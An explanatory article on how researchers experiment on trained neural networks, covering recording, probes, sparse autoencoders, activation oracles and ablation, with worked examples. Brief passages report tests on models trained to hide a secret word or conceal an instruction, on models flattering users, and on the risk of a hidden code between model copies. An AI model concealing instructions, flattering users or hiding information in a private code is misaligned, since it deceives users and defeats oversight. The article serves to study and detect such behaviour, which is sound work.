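# How researchers experiment on trained neural networks: recording, removing, forcing, differentiating and reading weights

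## What can be done to a trained network that cannot be done to a brain?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input list may encode a photograph or a stretch of text, and the output list may hold a score for each object the photograph could show or each word that could come next. Engineers write the program, but a training procedure sets the numbers it multiplies by. The procedure starts with random values and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the values stay fixed. To learn how the trained network produces its outputs, researchers can measure it, remove parts of it, or stimulate it. Neuroscientists do the same with brains, under much harder conditions.

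### Units, weights and layers

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron, which computes a single number from its inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, a stored number that sets how strongly that input affects the unit. It then adds up the products and another stored number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which changes with each input to the network while the weights stay the same.

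Units are arranged in layers. The first layer computes its activations from the input, and each later layer computes its own from those of the layer before it, up to the output. One such computation is called a forward pass, or a run.

A network with two inputs and two units in the middle is small enough to compute by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

The four weights from the inputs to the units are all 1, h2 has a bias of −1, and the weights from the two units to the output are 1 and −2. (These values come from a person, not from training, which is why they are so round.) Take the input in which both x1 and x2 are 1. The sum for h1 is 2 and the sum for h2 is 1, ReLU changes neither, and y is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The four possible inputs of zeros and ones give:

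| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or. The middle layer is necessary because a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant can't compute this function. The values of any such sum for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as its values for (0,1) and (1,0), but here the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. ReLU solves this by keeping h2 at zero until both inputs are on, when h2 lowers the output back to 0.

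### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network replaces each token with a stored list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the starting list plus the results of all earlier layers.

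A typical layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, by multiplying the residual stream by a separate table of weights for each. It compares the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one by multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the products. It turns the resulting scores into fractions that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies this average by another table of weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP is a bank of units like those in the small network, though usually with a smoother function than ReLU. The same bank runs separately at every position, so it carries no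 information between them.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still experiment on it. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a residual stream of 768 numbers per position, and 3,072 MLP units per layer. Researchers often find it more useful to follow a direction than a single number. A direction is a weighted combination of units, or of entries in the residual stream, treated as one quantity.

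### Why a network permits these experiments

A trained network is a file of weights plus the code that runs on them. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. The comparison suits experiments because a programmer can pause a program at any line, look at its variables, change one and let it continue. A researcher can likewise pause the small network after its middle layer, replace the 1 in h2 with any other number and let the last step run as usual, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the number came from.

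Researchers can also easily repeat a run almost exactly. The same weights and input give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences when the hardware adds numbers in a different order. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time because its program picks each token at random according to the probabilities, but researchers can fix the random choices or study the logits before any token is picked. If they change one thing between two runs, any difference in the results beyond rounding is due to that change. Biologists can only approximate this level of control by averaging over many trials.

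Anyone who has a trained network's file can easily read the numbers in it, but people have trouble making sense of them. The term "black box" describes that trouble. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic recalls that, for decades, the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were black boxes.

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, sees this access as a reason to test her field's methods on networks. Analyzing recorded activity usually suggests an explanation of how the system works. The experiment that would best test that explanation is often infeasible in an animal, but researchers can run it immediately in a network. Lindsay adds that network researchers have fewer excuses for unexplained results. A neuroscientist can point to brain chemistry or input from an unrecorded region, but in a network every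 number is available and no such outside factor exists.

### Olah's comparison, and what neuroscience can do now

Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is the best-known list of the advantages of studying a trained network rather than a brain. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is. He names six advantages and urges researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Neuroscience has advanced since then, and the survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, provides figures to compare with most of his points.

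**Recording.** The first item on Olah's list is the ability to record every unit for as many inputs as one likes. He says it is not unusual to record a whole network over millions of natural stimuli. The recordings contain no noise, the units do not tire, and a researcher who forgot to measure something can go back to exactly the same units. Brain recording has improved greatly, with Zanichelli and colleagues estimating a roughly hundredfold increase in data rate since 2008, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80 percent of the brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, researchers have recorded roughly half. The largest mouse recordings cover about one million neurons of the cortex, out of some 70 million in the whole brain, at two samples per second and with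 the animal's head fixed in place. When mice move freely, the number falls to around a thousand.

Two samples per second is far too slow to catch individual nerve impulses. The million-neuron recordings use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein lights up as calcium enters a firing cell, and the glow lags behind the electrical event. Faster methods record fewer cells. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* reports calcium activity from over 14,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, but voltage activity, which follows the impulses themselves, from only a little over 200. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse brain. Activations are the only signals that pass between a network's layers, whereas brains use hundreds of signalling chemicals, in addition to electrical activity, to adjust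 how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues count working sensors for about 12 to 15 of these chemicals.

**Wiring.** In neuroscience, a connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Olah points out that a network researcher has this map and also the strength and sign of every connection. In the small network, a researcher can tell from the weight of −2 between h2 and the output that h2 pushes y down, and exactly how strongly. *Trading places*, in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, calls this line of research "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems".

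Biological maps have grown quickly too. Researchers now have maps of about ten individual worms, the brain of a female fruit fly and the complete central nervous system of a male. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the contact points between neurons. Software detected those synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the cells. In a comparable piece of human cortex, researchers identified about 16,000 cells and fully proofread 104. Mapping also destroys the brain, because researchers have to fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under an electron microscope.

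The slices mostly show shape. They hold little information about which chemicals and receptors a synapse uses, so its strength remains a guess. For the worm, one team estimated strength from the number of successive slices that each synapse spans, which is a sensible proxy but doesn't measure the synapse's effect. Another team activated worm neurons one at a time and found that signals often travel differently from what the wiring predicts, because some of them bypass the synapses. A network has no such side channels. Of Olah's six points, this one has held up best, because even a complete brain map can lack the numbers that make up a network file. Nor did the worm's wiring diagram by itself explain the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*.

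**Repeated weights.** Many networks reuse the same weights. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, copies of each unit apply identical weights to different parts of the picture, so a researcher only has to study one copy. Olah estimates that this often reduces the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. He compares the roughly 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier. Transformers similarly share weights across token positions. A text of 500 tokens produces 500 activations of each MLP unit, but there is only one set of weights to examine. Better microscopes can't give neuroscientists this advantage because brains don't repeat their connections exactly, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

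**Researchers can build an input that activates a chosen unit.** Suppose a unit is active for pictures of dogs. It may detect dog heads, or only ears, or a texture that happens to appear with dogs. To separate these possibilities, feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the unit's activation. If a complete head emerges, with eyes and ears in the right places, the arrangement contributed to the activation. Olah cautions that researchers usually steer the process towards natural-looking images, so some of what appears may come from that constraint instead of from the unit.

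Adjusting an image step by step to excite a unit requires knowing the exact effect of every pixel on that unit, which nobody can compute for a living neuron. Neuroscientists get around this by training an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses and then optimizing images for the network. Olah doubts that this establishes the same causal link, because the image may contain things that excite the artificial network but not the real neuron. These networks have become more capable. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one fitted to 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, which predicts responses to videos it was not trained on. Olah's objection still applies, though less forcefully as the predictions improve, and neuroscientists can test whether an optimized image excites the real neuron by showing it to the animal.

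Researchers can intervene in a living brain with optogenetics. They add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons, then use light to switch those neurons on or off with millisecond timing. This is the nearest biological equivalent to overwriting an activation, and Olah considers it a major advance. The most systematic use so far is in the worm, where a team activated neurons one by one, watched the rest by calcium imaging and measured the signal between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of the 89,700 one-way pairs that 300 neurons can form. This is harder in larger animals because light scatters in tissue, the stimulating light can interfere with the recording, and calcium imaging misses many of the impulses that the stimulation sets off. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that researchers cannot systematically stimulate all of the roughly 100,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish because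 the larval stage is too short.

A network researcher can do the equivalent for every unit with a loop of code, limited only by computing time. The researcher also has finer control, because a single connection is as easy to change as a whole unit, whereas optogenetics switches cells. Anyone who keeps a copy of the file can restore the original network. In the essay's most ambitious example, a 2021 project rewrote a large piece of an image network from scratch and inserted the replacement into the model.

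Researchers all over the world can study the same unit in a trained network. Each laboratory animal has its own neurons, and even the team that finds an interesting one soon loses it, since probes come out, animals die and neurons change. Olah gives the example of unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, a car detector that he and his collaborators all know by its number. He describes thousands of such units as "footholds" for exploring the rest.

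Part of this gap has narrowed. Klioutchnikov, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous two- and three-photon multiplane imaging across cortical layers*, recorded from the same populations of neurons in freely moving mice over weeks, at five depths of the cortex. In the worm, a colour-labelling method lets researchers identify almost every neuron by name, so two laboratories can study corresponding cells in different animals. But they cannot send each other a copy of a brain. Olah's main point was that researchers can do this with a network, and that is true of any network whose owner publishes the weights.

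### The ethics of the experiments

Olah adds a bonus, "Reduced Moral Murkiness", to his six advantages. He writes that he cares intensely about animal welfare and accepts that the benefits of research can outweigh an animal's suffering, but feels fortunate not to have to make that judgment for each experiment. Work on networks also does not have to pass an ethics review board. He adds that people should think critically about whether there is a point at which artificial networks become moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, but he does not say where that point might lie or how anyone would recognize it. Unlike the other six, this advantage depends on the assumption that the networks being studied are not moral patients.

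### Seven operations

The access that Olah describes consists of a handful of operations, each used to answer a different question. None of them is enough by itself to turn numbers into an explanation. Lindsay makes a similar point about neuroscience, where "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

| Operation | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Saves the activations while inputs run through the network | For which inputs is this unit active? |
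| Ablation | Replaces an activation or weight with a value meant to carry no information | What does the network lose without this part? |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run | Does this part carry the difference between the two runs? |
| Clamping and steering | Holds a unit or direction at a chosen value, or adds a multiple of a direction | What happens to the output when this part is on, whatever the input? |
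| Taking gradients | Computes the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in an activation, input or weight | To which numbers is the output most sensitive at this input? |
| Reading weights | Inspects the stored numbers without running the network | Which units can act on which others, how strongly and in which direction? |
| Editing weights | Overwrites stored numbers and runs the altered network | How does behaviour change, across all inputs, when this connection changes? |

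## How is every unit recorded, and what do the recordings show?

Researchers record a unit by copying its value when the program computes it. They usually do this with a hook, a short function attached to one part of the network, such as the MLP in layer 5. When the network runs on an input, the program passes that part's result to the hook, which copies the numbers into a store called the cache. The run continues with the original numbers, so the hook doesn't change the output. With hooks on every part, a single run records the whole network. Attaching hooks requires control of the running program, which companies seldom give outsiders for their most capable models, though some remote services run users' hooks on large open models.

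In the small network, hooks on the middle layer would record h1 and h2 for all four inputs, or eight numbers in total. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a language model, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and each number takes up 2 bytes. Saving the stream once per layer takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 GB for a million tokens, compared with about 4 MB for the text itself. Saving the 14,336 MLP units in each layer adds 917,504 bytes per token, or about 918 GB per million tokens.

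Researchers rarely save every activation. They may save those from one layer or a random sample of tokens, or only a summary such as each unit's twenty highest activations. They lose little by discarding the rest, because they can repeat the run.

### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest way to guess what a unit responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that gave the unit its highest activations. In the small network, the top input for h2 is (1,1), which correctly suggests that h2 detects when both inputs are on. The top input for h1 is also (1,1), so anyone who looked only at top inputs would describe both units the same way and miss that h1 is also active, at half strength, when just one input is on.

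People often agree on what a unit's top inputs have in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed paid raters the 15 image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network, here trained to classify photographs of places. For each unit, the raters judged whether a phrase someone else had written described most of the patches. They agreed with the phrase for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first.

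Software can write the descriptions too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a method that generates captions for a unit's top images and generates new images from each caption. It uses the caption whose images activate the unit most as the description. This is a stricter test than reading the captions, because a plausible caption can still produce images that leave the unit inactive. In another test, researchers show people one strongly and one weakly activating image and ask which is which. Participants did better on units from the original networks than on units from scaled-up versions.

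### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on anyone's impression of the top images. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. Scoring a unit takes four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each location.
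2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all locations.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked region with the region that people labelled with a concept.

The score for a unit and a concept is

IoU = (area inside both regions) / (area inside at least one of them),

with both areas summed over the images. IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The small network gives a simple version of it. If h1 counts as active whenever it is above zero, it is active for three of the four inputs. Its IoU with "both inputs on" is 1/3, and its IoU with "at least one input on" is 1. The score therefore separates the two descriptions that the top input could not.

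Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the unit's region is small by construction. A unit that is active on 0.5 percent of the image area can score at most 0.1 for a concept that covers 5 percent of it, even if all the activity falls inside the concept. When raters checked the labels, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic ones in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of those written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns found there. A unit that responds to something Broden doesn't label scores badly, even if it responds consistently.

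The same score can test whether individual units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information and can be undone exactly by a later layer, so the network classifies images as well as before. Yet the mixtures matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original units. In this network, at least, training had aligned many concepts with single units.

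### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

In many other cases, concepts and units match poorly. In a small language model that Anthropic researchers studied in 2023, one unit was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A complete recording includes this unit's activation for every token, but researchers can't tell from a high value which of the four kinds of text caused it.

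The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit. For example, two units can represent three features, A, B and C, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the products.

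| Features present | First number | Second number | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU after each reading sets negative values to zero, so the network can correctly identify A or B when either occurs alone. When A and B occur together, it still identifies both, but at half strength. When all three features are present, the values cancel and all the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in this example.

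Superposition would explain polysemantic units, since every unit would take part in many features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It cites a 2024 result in which polysemantic units appeared even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own. The survey also explains why single units are more worth examining in some parts of a network than in others. In an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role. No such function acts on the residual stream, so a feature there can lie along any direction, and there is no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

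Recording every unit therefore gives researchers all the numbers, but doesn't show them which directions to read them along. Researchers have developed several ways to find these directions, and which one they use depends on whether they already know what they are looking for.

### Probes

A linear probe looks for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose the question is whether layer 12 represents the grammatical tense of a sentence. The researcher records that layer for several thousand sentences, labels each one as past or present, and trains a small classifier on part of the data. The classifier computes

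score = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b,

where the a's are the activations and training sets the w's and b. The researcher then measures its accuracy on the sentences it was not trained on. If it is high, the list of w's is a direction from which anyone can read tense.

In the small network, a probe with weights 1 and −2 on h1 and h2 perfectly detects whether exactly one input is on, using the same calculation as the output y. But no probe on this layer, however complicated, can detect which input is on, because (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical activations. In a real network, it is rarely this easy to prove that information is missing. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

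A high accuracy can mislead in the other direction, because a probe is itself a trained model. With enough flexibility it can memorize which activations go with which label, whatever the network represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

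If a probe reached 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and most of its accuracy would be weak evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes on random activations. Neither precaution removes the problem of correlated properties. Word frequency, for example, varies by part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may partly be detecting frequency.

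### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for a whole dictionary of directions without any labels. It is a small additional network that researchers train on recorded activations from one place in the model. From an activation a, it computes a longer list of feature values f, and from these it tries to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)

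â = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of the table W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 of them. Training adjusts both tables and both lists of biases to make the following quantity small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fn)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, which ReLU keeps from being negative, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

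The penalty produces the sparsity that researchers want, but it also makes every remaining value too low. Suppose the activation is one dictionary direction at strength s. If the autoencoder gives that feature the value f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 gets exactly zero. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage. A Top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature.

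The method rests on the assumption that the network itself combines a few features at a time in a roughly additive way, and the objective can prefer a neat description to the true one. Take two features that are perpendicular and always occur together at strength 1. Two separate entries cost 2λ. One entry that points halfway between them needs a value of about 1.41 to give the same reconstruction, so it costs only 1.41λ, and training will favour it. Barez and colleagues list other failures:

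- In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the features may never or almost never be active.
- Several entries may duplicate one concept.
- A general feature may stay silent where a more specific one has taken over its role, so a feature for animals might not respond to dogs.

A better reconstruction also doesn't reliably make the features more useful for other tasks. Cirillo and colleagues point out that the dictionary isn't guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher cares about.

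The features also come without names. Researchers usually name a feature, or have a language model name it, based on the inputs that activate it most, which brings back the difficulty with h1 and h2. They can test the name by forcing the feature on and watching the output. Many of these features respond to a single topic much more consistently than individual units do. Anyone can browse features from open models such as Google's Gemma on the website Neuronpedia.

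### Models that describe activations in words

More recently, researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. To create activations with known answers, they gave the target model an instruction, such as to reply with a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and recorded its activations while it processed the instruction. They then trained a second model to answer questions such as how the assistant words its replies.

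Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training in the hope that the model would learn to answer any question. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the program adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

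The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. The training set had about one million examples. Some were questions about the target model's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded position. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights and biases) and 90 for one with 70 billion, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

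Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, twenty models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the models followed an instruction they were trained to conceal, and the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52. The secrets did not appear in readable form in the text, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from models with this extra training. Both comparisons were with other methods that read internals, and methods that only prompted the model and read its replies did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

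*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports much less success with the published oracles on ordinary reasoning. The researchers judged 49.4 percent of the answers too vague to be useful, and some of the specific ones were badly wrong. When the target model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, for example, one answer was that the model was uncertain about the number of fish in a pond. Correct answers are affected by a problem the researchers call text inversion. The oracle was trained to predict nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, which anyone with the transcript could do without recording activations.

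To rule this out, Jakkli and colleagues compared cases in which the text was the same but the model's state should have been different. They gave the target model either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary fact missing, and inserted identical words into its reasoning. They then gave the oracle the activations at those words and asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. This is the strongest evidence against the published oracles, since an oracle that could read the model's state should have answered differently.

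Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results reflect how people scored the answers. When the original oracle had to detect whether a model was flattering the user, its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing, because it nearly always said no. But it gave "yes" a higher probability for a randomly chosen case of flattery than for a randomly chosen case without it 83 percent of the time, which is an AUC of 0.83. Scoring doesn't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC and got only 0.60 on their own flattery test, though with just twenty prompts.

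Bauer and colleagues also changed the training, mainly by asking questions about later reasoning that is hard to infer from the preceding text. On their own benchmark, where chance performance scores zero, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles still often invent details. A simple safeguard is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word task, this filter kept answers for 19.4 percent of the items, and 94.3 percent of those answers were right, compared with 46.6 percent without the filter.

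A natural language autoencoder needs no question-and-answer pairs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation a into a written explanation z, and the other, cut off at the layer from which a came, turns the explanation back into an activation R(z). Training minimizes the average of

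‖a − R(z)‖².

This is the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction term, with a paragraph of text replacing the list of feature values. The second copy used the explanations to recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so training could lead the two copies to use a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started by training both on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the explanations contained false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce that rate. General themes were right more often than names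 or quotations.

The method has still led to a discovery that others could check in the training data. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with answers still in the original language.

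Later work tries to make such descriptions easier to verify. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate, unchanged model answer questions about the reconstruction. Readers can inspect the reconstructed text themselves. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the autoencoders to the difference between two activations, which could help researchers compare versions of a model.

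Researchers do not yet know how much any of these tools reveal beyond what a model writes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) proposes a direct test in which an agent reads a transcript and estimates whether changing some detail of the input would have changed the model's behavior. Some agents get only the transcript, while others may also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Karvonen and others that such tools did not improve agents' predictions of this kind. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) accepts the result but argues that activations can still reveal which internal representations carry an intervention's effect to the text, information that a transcript does not contain. However, identifying those representations requires changing the model's input or activations, not just recording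 them.

### Present but not used

Even a perfect description of an activation leaves open whether the network uses the information in it. A third unit in the small network makes this easy to prove. Let h3 compute exactly what h2 computes, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and compare two versions of the output:

Version 1: y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

Version 2: y = h1 + 0·h2 − 2·h3

Both versions have the same activations and outputs for every input, so any method that works only from recordings must give the same result for both. In each version, h2 and h3 both detect perfectly that the two inputs are on, but version 1 uses only h2 and version 2 uses only h3. Recording more data cannot show which unit a version uses.

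In a large network, the unused information may be left over from an earlier step or be a by-product of another computation. A probe can detect it just as easily as information that determines the answer. To tell the two versions apart, a researcher has to read the output weights or interfere with the run. Setting h2 to zero when both inputs are on changes y from 0 to 2 in version 1 but has no effect in version 2.

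## What does removing a unit show?

Ablation means replacing an activation or weight with a value meant to carry no information. The simplest kind is setting a unit to zero during a run. The rest of the computation continues as usual, and the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

If the output gets worse when a researcher removes a unit, that suggests the network was using it, and an unchanged output suggests that it wasn't. Both inferences can be wrong, partly because later units still need a number as input, so the researcher has to replace the removed unit's output with another value.

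### The choice of replacement

Researchers commonly use one of four replacements:

- **Zero ablation** inserts 0.
- **Mean ablation** inserts the unit's average activation over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** inserts the activation the unit had on another input, drawn at random. Researchers usually average the results of many draws.
- **Optimal ablation** inserts the constant that changes the network's output least, on average over a set of inputs.

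In the small network, h2 is 0 for three inputs and 1 for the fourth, so its mean is 0.25. Zero and mean ablation of h2 give these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | y, intact | y with h2 set to 0 | y with h2 set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation changes only the output for (1,1), which fits the role of h2 as a detector of that input. Mean ablation changes all four outputs. For the first three inputs h2 was off, so the drop of 0.5 comes entirely from the 0.25 that the researcher inserted. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the network uses h2 for every input.

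Resampling inserts a 1 in a quarter of the draws. If that happens for (0,0), y becomes −2, which the intact network never produces because no input gives both h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. The average squared change in the output is 1 for zero ablation, 0.75 for mean ablation and 1.5 for resampling. The best constant replacement depends on how the researcher measures the change. It is the mean, 0.25, for the average squared change and 0 for the average absolute change.

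Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the method to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the network respond as if it had received a different input, or put it in a state that never occurred in training. For a part held at the constant a, they define

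gap(a) = average over inputs of L(output with the part held at a, ordinary output),

where L measures how far apart two outputs are. Optimal ablation uses the a with the smallest gap. No formula gives this value for a large network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step. The gap for random replacements, as in resampling, is an average of gap(a) over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value. The best constant carries no more information about the individual input than a random value does, so any extra damage from the random value must be spoofing.

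Li and Janson found that this extra damage was large when they ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11 percent of the gap from zero ablation, 18 percent of that from resampling and 33 percent of that from mean ablation. So most of the importance that the older methods assigned to a typical component came from the replacement value.

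Zero is sometimes a better choice than the mean. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that zeros did much less damage than means in a convolutional image network. This is probably because units followed by ReLU, like h2, are often at zero anyway, whereas the output of an attention head rarely is.

Optimal ablation, like mean and resample ablation, can't show that a network depends on a unit whose value never changes. If a unit has the value 5 for every input in the dataset, all three methods replace that value with 5, so the network performs just as well, even if it would fail without the unit.

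### Units with clear roles are not the most important ones

Recording often turns up units that are active for one kind of thing only, such as pictures of cats. Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether such units matter more than others. They worked with three image classifiers, from a small one for handwritten digits to a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each unit they computed

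selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that is active for one class only scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all classes scores 0. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" here means all the copies of it across the picture.

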